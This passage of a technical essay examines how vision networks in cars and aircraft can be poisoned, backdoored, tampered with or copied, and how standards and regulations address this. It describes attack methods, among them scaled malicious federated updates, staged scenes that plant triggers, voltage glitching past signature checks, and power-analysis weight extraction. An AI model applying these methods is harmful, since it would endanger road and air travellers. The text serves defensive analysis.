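Protecting the development environment prevents changes to data after it arrives, but does nothing about data that was misleading from the start. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* also covers an attacker who intercepts recordings on their way from the vehicle. Encryption and signatures work well against this interception because the attacker has to alter a message. They don't help if the vehicle accurately recorded a staged scene.

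Souly and colleagues cite earlier work which concluded that it is practical to poison a model trained on public data by changing parts of the web. For example, some image collections are lists of links, so an attacker can buy a lapsed web address and put different pictures there. A developer can compare each download with a fingerprint made when the collection was published, if the publisher supplied one. This would reveal later substitutions but not pictures that were already misleading at publication.

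Customers' cars are a harder case because the customer controls both the car and what it drives past. Suppose the car maker requests recordings of unusual 30 km/h signs from its fleet and receives 5,000 clips. If 20 people each submit 25 clips of signs they have altered, they supply 10% of the collection, although they own a tiny share of the cars. Developers look for rare cases because the network needs more training on them, so a staged rare case has a good chance of being selected.

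The car maker's own staff would probably label those signs correctly, which limits the attackers to clean-label methods. But some driving networks learn by imitating drivers, so the driver's action is the label. A customer could teach such a network to accelerate at a certain sticker by accelerating whenever the sticker is in view. In the "gas" experiment, a network learned this kind of association from a small share of the data, though only in a simulated task with an artificial patch.

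Another way to use a fleet is **federated learning**, in which each vehicle trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the weight changes to a central server, so nobody at the company sees the recordings. The server then averages the changes. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* applies this method to runway images and notes that outsiders may inject poisoned data into a participant's collection.

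*Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) describes how such an attack works in a group of drones that learn to recognise false satellite signals. The attacker trains one drone's model to accept false signals with a certain feature. A plain average over 20 drones would shrink that change to a twentieth, so the attacker multiplies it by 20 before sending it to the server. If the server gives more weight to accurate participants, the attacker can also report a falsely high accuracy.

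The proposed defence assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the drones and that the server has some trusted data. The first assumption is reasonable if attackers have to break into drones one at a time. It is weaker for a fleet of identical vehicles, where a single software flaw could let an attacker take over most of them at once.

### Pre-trained networks and bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the software components in a product, usually with their suppliers, versions and hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. When a researcher publishes a flaw in an image library, a carmaker can search its lists and find every affected model of car.

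The list is much less useful for a pre-trained network. It might record the network's name, its publisher and the hash of its weights. The entries for a clean version and a backdoored version could be identical except for the hash. Hashes also differ between harmless versions, so a different hash doesn't indicate a backdoor. An engineer who suspected a backdoor could look for it by reading the code of an open-source library, but not by reading a network's weights.

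The developer's training may also leave much of the original network in place. Ahmari and colleagues started from a network that someone else had trained on everyday photographs. They kept all of its layers fixed for the first 120 rounds of training and then adjusted only the last four layers, so most of the layers that process landing pads are unchanged. If the original network had contained a backdoor, the new training would not have removed it from those layers, though a backdoor made for everyday photographs would not necessarily affect landing decisions.

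Clause 6 of ISO/SAE 21434 requires a developer who uses an off-the-shelf component to gather its security documentation and judge whether the component suits its intended use. The documentation for a network downloaded from a public site may be a single page about accuracy. The developer can then reject the network, train a new one at considerable cost, or accept the risk.

A bill of materials is more useful for the training tools, which are ordinary software, because it can reveal a compromised library. But it records only what was installed, not what happened during training. Schröder and Breier describe backdoor attacks that don't alter the training data. The attacker makes the training computer skip instructions, adds a few malicious neurons to a finished network, or replaces the whole network file.

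### Provenance records and signed datasets

Bills of materials for AI add models and datasets, which ordinary software bills of materials leave out. Of the two common formats, CycloneDX has had fields for both since 2023 and SPDX since 2024. A developer can use them to record which datasets were used to train a network, where those datasets came from, and which earlier network it builds on.

These records are most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If a labelling company admits that an employee altered pictures in March, the car maker can find every network trained on that batch. They are much less useful as a warning, because developers fill them in themselves, and an entry for a million pictures doesn't identify the 250 bad ones.

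Signing a dataset makes the record harder to falsify. The developer computes a hash of each picture together with its label, combines these into one hash for the whole collection, and signs the result. If anyone later changes even one label, the combined hash no longer matches the signed one. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the collection is the one the developer signed.

But the signature doesn't show that the labels were right on the day of signing, and an authorised employee can sign altered data. It also doesn't prove that the developer trained the network on the signed data. Repeating a large training run and comparing the weights may not settle this, because such runs often give slightly different weights even with the same data. The reviewer then has to rely on the training server's logs, which are only as trustworthy as the server.

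Developers could also limit how many examples they accept from any one contributor. If the findings on language models carry over, this limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage. In a collection of a million pictures, a limit of 0.1% would allow one person to supply 1,000.

### Replacing or altering the weights

The existing standards work much better once training is finished. The signature check on the model file stops an attacker from installing different weights, just as it would with ordinary code. The unit checks the signature before it installs an update and again each time it starts (secure boot).

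The signature must cover the network's weights, which developers can easily overlook if the unit loads them separately as data. The unit should also reject old versions. Otherwise an attacker could install an older, validly signed network that still misreads a traffic sign the latest version handles.

An attacker with the unit on a workbench may be able to defeat the signature check. Briefly disturbing the power supply can make the processor skip the instruction that rejects a bad file. Breier and Hou say suitable equipment costs tens of US dollars for voltage disturbances and a few hundred for electromagnetic ones. They add that researchers have disturbed even processors certified for the highest automotive safety level, so protection against accidental faults doesn't guarantee protection against deliberate ones.

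In a review of ten published hardware attacks, seven used a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and only four attacked a cryptographic computation. Manufacturers should therefore probably lock these functions before paying for stronger encryption.

Secure boot also leaves the weights exposed after start-up, once the unit has copied them into working memory. In some memory chips, software can flip bits by reading neighbouring cells very rapidly (Rowhammer). If the unit stores a weight of 0.5 as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Many neural networks in vehicles use 8-bit integers instead, where the worst single flip turns a 5 into −123. This change is smaller, but Schröder and Breier list bit flips in stored parameters among the known ways to plant a backdoor.

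The danger to current cars is uncertain. According to Breier and Hou, researchers have mostly shown these memory effects on platforms other than automotive microcontrollers, and an attacker would first need to run software on the unit. Learned components may be more exposed than most car electronics because they often run on larger computers with ordinary memory chips.

Unlike most data in working memory, weights shouldn't change while the car is driving, so the unit can detect changes by recomputing their hash at intervals. Hashing a 20-megabyte model at 200 megabytes a second takes a tenth of a second. Memory that corrects single-bit errors also helps, although attackers have sometimes managed to flip several bits at once.

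Secure boot checks that the network's file has not changed since the developer signed it, so if the network already had a backdoor at signing, the file will pass this check for the life of the car.

### Copying the model

Keeping the weights secret is harder than keeping them intact. The manufacturer can encrypt the model file and store the key in a protected chip, but the unit has to decrypt the weights to use them. An attacker can try to read the decrypted weights from memory through a debug port. An analyst using the example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 can rate this attack as very hard even if the port is open.

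Giving each car its own key doesn't solve this, because every car of the same type still contains the same weights. The attacker can work on second-hand cameras in a laboratory for as long as necessary, and can break a few in the process.

Analysts may not record secrecy as a goal, because copying a file doesn't cause a crash. The French reference architecture lists integrity as the only security need of the vehicle's software, including its AI software.

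If the debug port is locked, the attacker can measure the chip's power consumption, which depends slightly on the numbers it is processing. The attacker shows the camera known pictures and works on one 8-bit weight at a time. For each of the weight's 256 possible values, the attacker predicts how the consumption should vary from picture to picture. The value whose predictions best match the measurements is probably the right one. A million weights take 256 million comparisons, which a computer can manage. Chips that do many multiplications at once make the measurements much noisier, so the practical effort varies greatly.

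An attacker can also copy a model without opening the unit, by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. This is easy if the outputs include exact scores. With the simple 3,072-value model, an attacker who changes one input value at a time can calculate every weight in about 3,072 queries.

A car reveals much less. If the dashboard shows one of 43 signs, each answer contains at most log₂ 43, or about 5.4 bits of information. Copying a million 8-bit weights exactly requires 8 million bits, or about 1.5 million answers. With a screen in front of the camera showing one sign a second, that would take at least 17 days. But an attacker rarely needs an exact copy. Training another network on the recorded answers until it makes similar mistakes is usually enough, and may take far fewer answers.

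Online services can limit how many queries a customer sends. A car maker can't easily do this, since a camera is supposed to read every sign it sees. But the car maker can hide confidence scores and remove detailed outputs from the diagnostic port, which costs little.

### What an attacker gains from a copy

An attacker with the real weights can design a sticker directly against the car's network, instead of designing it on a substitute network and hoping it transfers. The attacker can also test thousands of designs on a computer and print only those that work. Without the weights, every reliable test requires the real camera.

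In Wang and colleagues' tests, most patterns designed on substitute networks failed on production cars. In a separate study, redesigned patterns made with knowledge of the network often worked in simulation. The two studies used different cars and conditions, so comparing them doesn't show how much a stolen model would help an attacker. But a theft would remove whatever protection now comes from patterns transferring poorly between networks.

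Secrecy offers much less protection against poisoning. Liao and colleagues used a network of the same type as their target to choose where to put the mud. When they placed it at random instead, the attack's average success rate against one detector fell by only about 3 percentage points.

A manufacturer that discovers its network's weights have been stolen can replace its keys, but the stolen weights still match those in every car on the road. To make the copy less useful, the manufacturer has to retrain the network and update the whole fleet. Some of the attacker's stickers may still work after the update, because a network retrained on mostly the same data resembles the stolen one much more than any public substitute does.

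## Monitoring, vulnerabilities and retraining after entry into service

A traffic-sign recogniser may resist every known adversarial sticker when it is approved and fail against one published a year later. Both industries expect companies to monitor for new attacks and respond to them. Their procedures suit ordinary software, in which an engineer can locate and correct a flaw. The usual remedy for a trained network is retraining, which may also change how it behaves in situations unrelated to the attack.

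### Duties for aircraft in service

DO-355A/ED-204A applies after DO-326A, once the authority has approved the design. The EUROCAE edition, *Information Security Guidance for Continuing Airworthiness* (2020), covers operation, support, maintenance, administration and decommissioning, including the ground equipment that affects the security of the aircraft's systems. An airline that subcontracts maintenance remains responsible for security. Decommissioning matters more for the runway detector than for most avionics, because a scrapped unit still contains the model's weights. EUROCAE notes that manufacturers and airlines may negotiate the measures commercially, so an airline may have to pay for some of them.

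A companion document, DO-392/ED-206, covers how to handle security events. The European edition, EUROCAE's *Guidance on Security Event Management* (2022), addresses manufacturers, suppliers and operators. RTCA's *Guidance for Security Event Management* (2023) divides the work into preparation, detection, analysis, response and recovery. A report of a vulnerability counts as an event even if nobody has exploited it, and the guidance extends to the supply chain. A supplier that discovered altered labels in its training data would therefore need to assess the discovery as an event, even if every aircraft had behaved normally.

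RTCA acknowledges that few security functions on today's aircraft work in real time, and that it is difficult to declare an anomaly an attack. It wants later editions to cover the subject in more detail. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-72 SG-3*, gives March 2027 as the target for the next edition of the event guidance, while an earlier target was December 2025.

### Duties for cars in service

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company collects security information from sources such as researchers, suppliers and vehicle logs, and evaluates whether it is relevant to a product. It then analyses weaknesses to see whether anyone could exploit them, and manages the resulting risks. If a vulnerability calls for an incident response, the company writes a plan for that case.

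UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) also legally requires the manufacturer to monitor vehicles continually after registration and to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers. The manufacturer must respond to threats "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation doesn't specify a number of days. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results to the approval authority and confirm that its protections still work. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's security management system.

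These duties last until no vehicle of the type is still in operation. A network trained in 2026 could need updating in the 2040s, and the company would still need the training data, the training software and people who understood both. The camera's processor might also be unable to run a more robust network. The regulation requires approval documents to remain available for at least ten years after production ends, but doesn't mention training data.

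The web page *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the checks made by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, as audits of management systems with interviews. An auditor can confirm that a company has a monitoring process without learning whether it would detect a sticker used to fool a machine-learning model.

### What counts as a vulnerability in a model

Regulation 155 defines a vulnerability as a weakness, in an asset or a protective measure, that a threat can exploit. This leaves unclear whether a new sticker that misleads the sign recogniser is a new vulnerability. Nearly every image network has inputs that mislead it, so one could argue that the recogniser was vulnerable from the start and the sticker only makes the attacker's work easier. A company that had already accepted this risk would then have little reason to investigate. If each sticker instead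 counts as a new vulnerability, the list never ends, because attackers can vary the shape, colour and position indefinitely.

A more practical answer is to report vulnerabilities in networks the way people report them in ordinary software. They report a particular buffer overflow, not the use of C, even though C makes memory errors easy. A report on a network could name its version, the kind of alteration and the effect, such as "Version 4.2 reads 30 as 80 when a sticker covers up to a tenth of the sign." It would also need the alteration's measured success rate, because a network that misreads one altered sign in a thousand is much less of a concern than one that misreads half. Neither Regulation 155 nor ISO/SAE 21434 sets a threshold for this rate.

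### A new sticker and a new software flaw

Suppose researchers publish a printable sticker designed on a public neural network. A car maker tests it and finds that its own sign recogniser misreads 12 of 20 altered 30 km/h signs as 80. Wang and colleagues' tests on production cars suggest that it is uncommon but possible for an attack to transfer in this way. In the same week, another team discloses a buffer overflow in the camera's image decoder.

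The overflow is listed in a public vulnerability database with an identifier, the decoder's name and the affected versions. A program matches the entry with the car maker's software bill of materials and alerts the security team. The sticker paper names only a research network. The attack may never get an identifier, and even if it did, the bill of materials would probably have no matching component. Somebody at the car maker has to read the paper, suspect that the attack is relevant and print the sticker to test it.

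Under ISO/SAE 21434, companies define triggers that determine which security information they examine. A list of component names would miss a paper that describes a working attack without naming the component. The trigger "traffic sign recognition" would catch that paper, along with many attacks that don't work on the car. Grimm and colleagues point out that the standard's triage only filters information for relevance and doesn't rank it by urgency. A paper on a working attack could therefore wait behind others that merely look relevant.

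Engineers analyze the overflow by starting at the faulty line of code and tracing its effects up to the vehicle. Grimm and colleagues observe that vulnerabilities are often caused by such a line. With the sticker, engineers have no equivalent starting point, because the network's wrong answer results from many weights that also produce the right answers for other signs. They can measure when the network fails, but they can't identify which part to correct.

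The risk rating may not change either. If an analyst uses the attack-vector method and has classed the sticker as a physical attack, the risk value stays at 2 after publication, whereas the attack-potential method now gives 5. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, but according to Grimm and colleagues, ISO/SAE 21434 mentions only in a side note that threat scenarios can be updated during event evaluation.

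### What a vehicle's log can show

Suppose someone puts the sticker on a real sign. The car's log might record that the camera read 80 with high confidence at a certain time and place. Mud or an old map could cause the same mismatch between the camera's reading and the map.

Suppose the fleet reports 10,000 such disagreements a day, of which stickers cause 10. A filter that flags 90% of the sticker cases and 1% of the others will produce 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Grouping the reports by location helps, because if 50 cars start misreading the same sign one afternoon, the company has a good reason to inspect it. But a lorry that splashed mud on the sign could produce the same pattern. To tell mud from a sticker, the company needs a picture of the sign or someone to go and look at it.

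Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have the forensic capability to analyse attempted and successful attacks. A manufacturer could reasonably take this to include keeping camera images from just before a disputed reading, but the regulation doesn't specify what to record. Keeping more of these images makes the privacy duty harder to meet.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company can start an incident response only through vulnerability management. Grimm and colleagues object that a company may detect an incident before it knows the vulnerability, and should then limit the damage first. They based this on a comparison with general IT security procedures, because the car industry had little experience of its own in 2023. The objection is particularly relevant to neural networks, since finding out why one failed could take months.

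### The runway detector in service

Suppose researchers publish the pair of painted lines that shifts the runway detector's centreline by 7.5 metres. RTCA's event guidance excludes attacks by physical means, so the manufacturer could set the paper aside without assessing it. However, the guidance treats jamming and spoofing of navigation signals as attacks even if they leave the avionics uncompromised, and the painted lines likewise mislead a sensor without compromising the equipment. This is a reasonable argument for assessing the paper, but the explicit exclusion probably outweighs it. The manufacturer is still free to assess the paper.

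If someone painted the lines at a real airport, the crew might notice that the detector disagreed with the satellite position and take over. They would probably report a fault, and the mechanics would test the detector, find nothing wrong and return it to service. Ordinary safety reporting might reveal the pattern after several crews complained about the same runway.

According to RTCA, pilots receive little or no training in aircraft information security. RTCA recommends that their failure checklists allow for security causes even when nobody can confirm an attack during the flight. A checklist that told the crew to stop using the detector after any large disagreement would protect the aircraft whether the cause was an attack with paint or an ordinary fault.

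### Why retraining is a large change

A programmer can correct the overflow by adding a check on the image's size, then test that check and the code that depends on it. But retraining the sign recogniser to resist the sticker may change every weight.

Suppose retraining raises a network's accuracy on 100,000 ordinary test pictures from 99.0% to 99.2%. The retrained network makes 200 fewer errors, but it may have corrected 700 old errors and introduced 500 new ones. Comparing the results picture by picture will reveal the new errors in the test set, but not those on roads the test set doesn't cover. The network may also have become more sensitive to a sticker used in an earlier attack, so the testers have to repeat the earlier attacks and design new ones.

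To claim with 95% confidence that a retrained network misreads a sign less than once in 100,000 times, testers need about 300,000 readings without an error. Readings by the old network don't count towards this total unless the engineers can show that retraining didn't affect them. Running recorded images through the retrained network is fairly cheap, but repeating track trials and test flights costs more.

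The company can avoid much of this work by changing the code around the network, for example so that a sign alone no longer raises the car's speed. The change is small, easy to test, and also protects against sticker attacks that nobody has published. Grimm and colleagues include temporary loss of function among the possible responses to an incident. Drivers lose a convenient feature, so the choice is harder if they have paid for it.

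### Change rules for aircraft

European rules classify changes to an aircraft's design as minor or major, and major changes need more involvement from the authority. In a consultation on the draft of DO-326B/ED-202B, EUROCAE (2024) said that the existing guidance on this classification could be improved for information security. It also wanted to define the minimum work for a change that introduces a security threat to a product certified without security requirements, and to make it easier to install security updates on certified products.

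The revised change impact analysis should help with the decoder's overflow, because engineers can identify what the correction affects. Retraining the runway detector leaves its interfaces, loading procedure and access rights unchanged. A questionnaire that concentrated on these would make the change seem to have little effect on security, even though the network may respond differently to any misleading scene. If the engineers instead consider which of the detector's outputs could change, they have to include all of them, and the analysis no longer reduces the amount of testing.

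### Change rules for cars

Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of any change to a vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity performance or the required documents. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for further assessment and tests.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) separately covers software updates. The UN (2021) definition of software includes digital data as well as instructions, so new weights fall within it. The manufacturer must consider whether existing test results still cover the vehicle after an update. This is the most useful rule for a retrained network, because the old results will often no longer apply. For each update, the manufacturer must also record which systems it may affect and confirm that it has passed verification and validation. But the regulation doesn't specify how to verify a network, and the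 manufacturer makes the first judgement itself.

ISO 24089, the standard for software update engineering, covers how a company assembles an update package, identifies the cars that should receive it, distributes it and records the results. Its final draft counts data associated with programs as software but excludes the development of software for vehicle functions. A company could therefore follow the standard and still deliver a badly retrained network.

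Regulators are still working out how updates affect existing approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA* lists a February 2026 action plan that includes a numbering system for approval extensions to account for updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), an April proposal would clarify how manufacturers can demonstrate compliance, with ISO 24089 as non-mandatory supporting guidance.

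### How quickly each industry can respond

Researchers can publish an attack as soon as it works on one network, but a car maker has to retrain, test and distribute a new network before its fleet is safe from that attack. Over-the-air updates avoid a workshop visit, but the network still has to be retrained and tested. An aircraft manufacturer may also need approval for the change, after which maintenance staff have to load the new network into each aircraft.

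If relevant attacks appear at a rate of r per month and each takes t months to deal with, the average number of published attacks without a remedy is r × t, which grows in proportion to the response time. The examples below assume one relevant attack every six months, and their response times are also assumptions.

| Response | Time needed | Average number of attacks without a remedy |
|---|---|---|
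| Restrict a car function over the air | 2 weeks | 0.08 |
| Retrain a car's network | 4 months | 0.67 |
| Retrain and reapprove an aircraft's network | 18 months | 3 |

With these figures, an aircraft manufacturer that relied only on retraining would always be behind, but it could still keep the aircraft safe by restricting when crews may use the detector.

Faster updates can also spread a bad network to a whole fleet in days. Sending each update to 1% of cars first would reveal common errors, but probably not a weakness to stickers that fool the network, because few of those cars would pass one. The company also has to know which version each car is running. BSI lists ISO/PAS 25090:2026, a new specification on vehicle configuration information, with a date of 27 October 2026.

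### Recordings from vehicles in service

Camera recordings from customers' cars are probably the best way to find altered signs on the road. They are also the natural source of retraining pictures, so customers can influence the next network by staging scenes. This risk is highest just after an attack, when the company requests pictures from its fleet of signs with the sticker used in the attack.

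The threat list in Regulation 155 covers intruders and dishonest staff who misuse the servers that hold vehicle data, but it has no entry for a customer who stages a scene that is then recorded accurately.

A company can reduce the risk by using customers' recordings to detect the attack and making its own pictures for training. For the sticker attack, staff could print the published pattern and photograph it on many signs. This costs more and gives less variety, but the company knows who made each picture.

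A company that trains on customers' recordings can limit each car's contribution only if it keeps a record of which car each recording came from. That record is also personal data. If the company deletes it to protect its customers, it can no longer tell whether 500 clips came from 500 cars or from one.

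## Rules and standards written to fill the gaps

Regulators and standards committees have written several supplements on attacks against trained models. The best explicitly cover evasion, poisoning and model theft, and apply to the training data as well as the finished model. But as of October 2026, none generally obliges manufacturers to protect a runway detector or a road-sign recogniser against these attacks. Some are drafts and others are voluntary. The EU's AI Act is law, but it applies to aircraft and cars only through separate rules for each sector.

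### EASA's three security objectives

EASA published the most detailed aviation text in March 2024, as Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine-learning applications. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with people and may act automatically under their supervision (Level 2). A runway detector that guides the autopilot would probably be Level 2.

EASA bases the security part on AMC 20-42, its guidance on aircraft security, which in turn accepts the DO-326A process. It adds three objectives:

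- **IS-01:** identify the security risks that affect safety, for each AI-based system and its data sets, including threats specific to machine learning.
- **IS-02:** document how to mitigate those risks.
- **IS-03:** verify that the security controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

IS-01's mention of data sets matters most because it covers the training images, which an engineer working inwards from the aircraft's interfaces would miss.

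EASA suggests considering evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. The first two terms have roughly their usual meanings. In an **oracle attack**, the attacker sends a model chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare an evasion attack or to copy the model. EASA warns against treating this only as a loss of intellectual property, since what the attacker learns can make later attacks more harmful. This warning gives engineers a reason to consider stolen weights, which get no severity rating in an ordinary aircraft assessment. But reading the weights out of a scrapped unit involves no queries, so an engineer who followed the description literally could still overlook that kind of theft.

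EASA describes evasion as finding small changes to the input that cause large changes in the output. The false lines painted beside a runway are not a small change, and the concept paper may not cover them. EASA refers to "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which DO-356A defines to exclude physical attacks. It also says that AMC 20-42 applies to machine learning only once it has been adapted to the technology's peculiarities. One applicant could reasonably read this as a request to include the lines, but another could point out that EASA never removed the exclusion.

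### How the objectives would work in practice

The objectives define what an applicant has to achieve but leave the methods largely open. For IS-02, EASA refers to a list of controls in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2021 report by ENISA. For IS-03, it expects a combination of analysis, security-oriented robustness testing and reviews, but gives no acceptable attack success rate.

One method it does name is STRIP, which looks for backdoor triggers. The tester blends a suspect picture with many ordinary pictures and runs the network on each blend. An ordinary road sign becomes hard to recognise, so the network's answers vary. If the picture contains a trigger that survives the blending, the network keeps giving the attacker's answer. Entropy is a convenient measure of the variation:

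H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of blends that get answer i. If 100 blends all produce "80", H is 0, which is suspicious. If the answers are spread evenly over eight different signs, H is 3.

EASA suggests using STRIP to verify resistance to poisoning before the model enters service. This can work if the attacker put the trigger into the training images, because the tester can screen them. It doesn't help if the backdoor came with a pre-trained network, because the tester then has no images containing the trigger. STRIP would also need changes for the runway detector, which outputs positions in an image rather than a type of sign.

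In the concept paper, EASA acknowledges that no protective measure has proved effective in all cases, and that protection may degrade faster than in standard aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks. For the runway detector, this supports a rule that the autopilot stops using the detector's output once it differs greatly from the readings of other instruments.

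EASA allows an applicant who cannot fully meet the objectives on explaining or verifying a model to compensate with an extra layer of protection, such as a backup. It calls this safety risk mitigation and does not intend it to make up for incomplete work on information security. The applicant could presumably still count the backup as a mitigation under IS-02, but only after identifying the attack it is supposed to contain.

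### Scaling by security assurance level

EASA scales the three objectives by security assurance level (SAL), from SAL 3 down to SAL 1. Depending on the objective and the level, the applicant must meet the objective with independence, meet it with no requirement for independence, or negotiate with the authority over whether and how to meet it.

SALs are an awkward fit for IS-01 because, under DO-356A, the developer assigns a SAL to a security measure, while IS-01 is about identifying risks, which happens before anyone has chosen a measure. An applicant could use the highest SAL expected for the system. That would work for an altered model file, where the signature check is an obvious measure and has its own SAL. It is harder for a misleading scene, because the industry has not settled whether a network's own resistance to attack can have a SAL.

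### Whether the concept paper binds anyone

EASA states that the concept paper is not definitive guidance, but the agency may refer to it in a project's certification review items, which record how the applicant will meet the rules on new or disputed subjects. For the first learned systems, EASA expects to combine these items with special conditions. An applicant could therefore have to meet the three objectives as part of an agreed certification basis years before they become general rules.

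The paper also applies beyond the aircraft. EASA allows developers in other parts of aviation to use the principles of AMC 20-42 until they have their own guidance, and the paper's use cases include detecting debris on runways. This partly answers the complaint that ground applications have no counterpart to the DO-326A documents, because an airport that used a network to warn controllers of blocked runways would at least have a list of attacks to consider.

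How to certify retrained components remains unresolved. EASA lists several certification rules that may need new guidance for learned components. One defines what belongs to the approved type design, another sets which design records a company must keep, and a third classifies changes as minor or major. The first could affect how the other two apply. If the type design includes the training data as well as the weights, correcting a label is a design change and the company must keep the old label on record. If it includes only the weights, nobody may be required to keep the training data that investigators would need if they suspected poisoning.

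### The proposed European rules

EASA began turning its ideas into regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it published on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). EASA describes the contents as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act. That section contains the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

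In December 2025 EASA told the RTCA security committee that its proposed AI rules did not cover cybersecurity, although one would expect them to include protection against attacks on models. Trade press descriptions of the proposal are consistent with this. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* lists its subjects as AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* emphasises transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life.

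EASA did not convert the concept paper's objectives into rules one for one. Its slides from November 2025 show that it kept some ethics objectives unchanged and moved others under different headings. The three security objectives may yet return elsewhere. EASA could reasonably leave cybersecurity to CS 25.1319 and Part-IS, which already bind aircraft applicants and aviation organisations, and its terms of reference for this rulemaking task include Part-IS in their list of regulations. But unless someone amends the guidance under those rules, applicants will be left with guidance that uses the old definition of an electronic interaction and does not mention poisoned labels.

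The proposal was not yet law in September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would follow. The second proposal is supposed to work out the requirements for each part of aviation, so changes to aircraft security rules would fit more naturally there.

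EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds material on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge), and Level 3 systems, where people may be remote or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). The security objectives matter more at Level 3 than at the two lower levels because a system without a pilot to notice a wrong approach needs more protection from deliberately caused errors.

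EASA's conference paper suggests that a tool that uses AI may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Suppose a supplier uses a model to label a million runway images. Checking every label by hand would avoid the need to qualify the model but remove most of the reason for using it. Checking only a sample would not be full verification, so the supplier would probably have to qualify the labelling model, which an attacker could also poison.

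The same paper suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants in a first discussion, including how they selected, labelled and protected their data sets and how they will detect cyber threats after deployment. Authorities can start asking these questions immediately, but lacking a good answer would not in itself break a rule.

### The industry standard and the FAA

EASA expects to rely on industry standards for much of the detail. The main candidate is SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, the first certification standard for machine learning. The standard, from the committees G-34 and WG-114, was still a draft in 2025. It is intended to support development assurance for safety-related aviation products that use AI, meaning evidence that the developers specified, trained and checked the product properly.

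That purpose doesn't by itself include deliberate attacks, which the Aerospace Industries Association had wanted the first edition to cover. Development assurance is meant to catch mistakes by people who are trying to do the work correctly. It might require records of every data set, which would help an investigator trace poisoned images. But it gives the developer no reason to suspect that a labeller is dishonest, or that somebody has studied the finished network to find where to paint false lines.

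In the concept paper, EASA named these committees and the joint security committee behind DO-326A as sources of future standards. An applicant may therefore need one document on learning and another on attacks for the same network. The security committee's next main opportunity to address such attacks, DO-356B, is not due for publication until March 2029.

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA says it intends to work within existing aviation requirements, introduce AI incrementally, and use industry standards. It also distinguishes learned systems, whose behaviour is fixed before they enter service, from learning systems, which continue to change in operation. The runway detector is a learned system as long as its weights change only through controlled updates.

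The roadmap sets a direction but creates no requirements for applicants. For security, applicants in the United States still follow the FAA's special conditions. These would cover a replaced model file but offer little help against a scene painted to mislead the model, because the person who paints it does not access or change any system.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to security engineers

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to automotive components that use AI. The document covers safety requirements for the AI system, data, verification and validation, safety analysis, and measures during operation.

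It covers unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in the AI, but not by an attacker. It is therefore useful for showing that the sign recogniser copes with mud and low sun, while the sticker case still falls under ISO/SAE 21434. As a publicly available specification, it is also voluntary.

ISO/PAS 8800 still requires work that security engineers could use, especially on data. Suppose the sign recogniser's supplier has 100,000 labelled pictures and an attacker has changed 250 of the labels. The safety team checks a random sample of 1,000 pictures, which will contain two or three of the altered ones on average. The team may reasonably conclude that about 0.25% of the labels are wrong, accept that rate and correct the few it found.

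A security engineer would ask whether one person had changed those two or three labels and whether all the pictures contained the same yellow square. An attack of this size might succeed, since 250 examples were enough in the language models Souly and colleagues tested. The safety team could estimate the error rate correctly and still not detect the attack. For the data work to serve both safety and security, the supplier would need to record who made each label and send unexplained errors to the security team.

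ISO plans to develop the specification into a series of standards numbered ISO 8800. The specification expires at the end of 2027 unless ISO extends it, so the committee has a reason to decide on the successor by then. The new series could state more clearly which team analyses a deliberate alteration, but it would still be a safety standard. The simplest solution would be for it to refer to ISO/SAE 21434 where the two overlap.

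That reference would be more useful if ISO/SAE 21434 addressed trained models. The themes listed in December 2025 for its second edition did not include AI, and its developers expected the work to take more than three years. The standard is therefore unlikely to supply a method for rating stickers before 2029. The committee could still add AI to the list during that time.

The United Nations forum responsible for Regulation 155 also has an informal working group on AI. The group prepares proposals for the participating countries to vote on and cannot impose requirements by itself. It could have more effect than the ISO committees in the long run, because UN regulations are binding in the countries that apply them. The most direct improvement would be to add altered scenes, poisoned training data and stolen weights to the threats in Annex 5 of Regulation 155.

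### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the developer must include measures against four groups of threats:

- poisoning of training data or of pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

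The developer has to address prevention and detection, and also the response to an attack.

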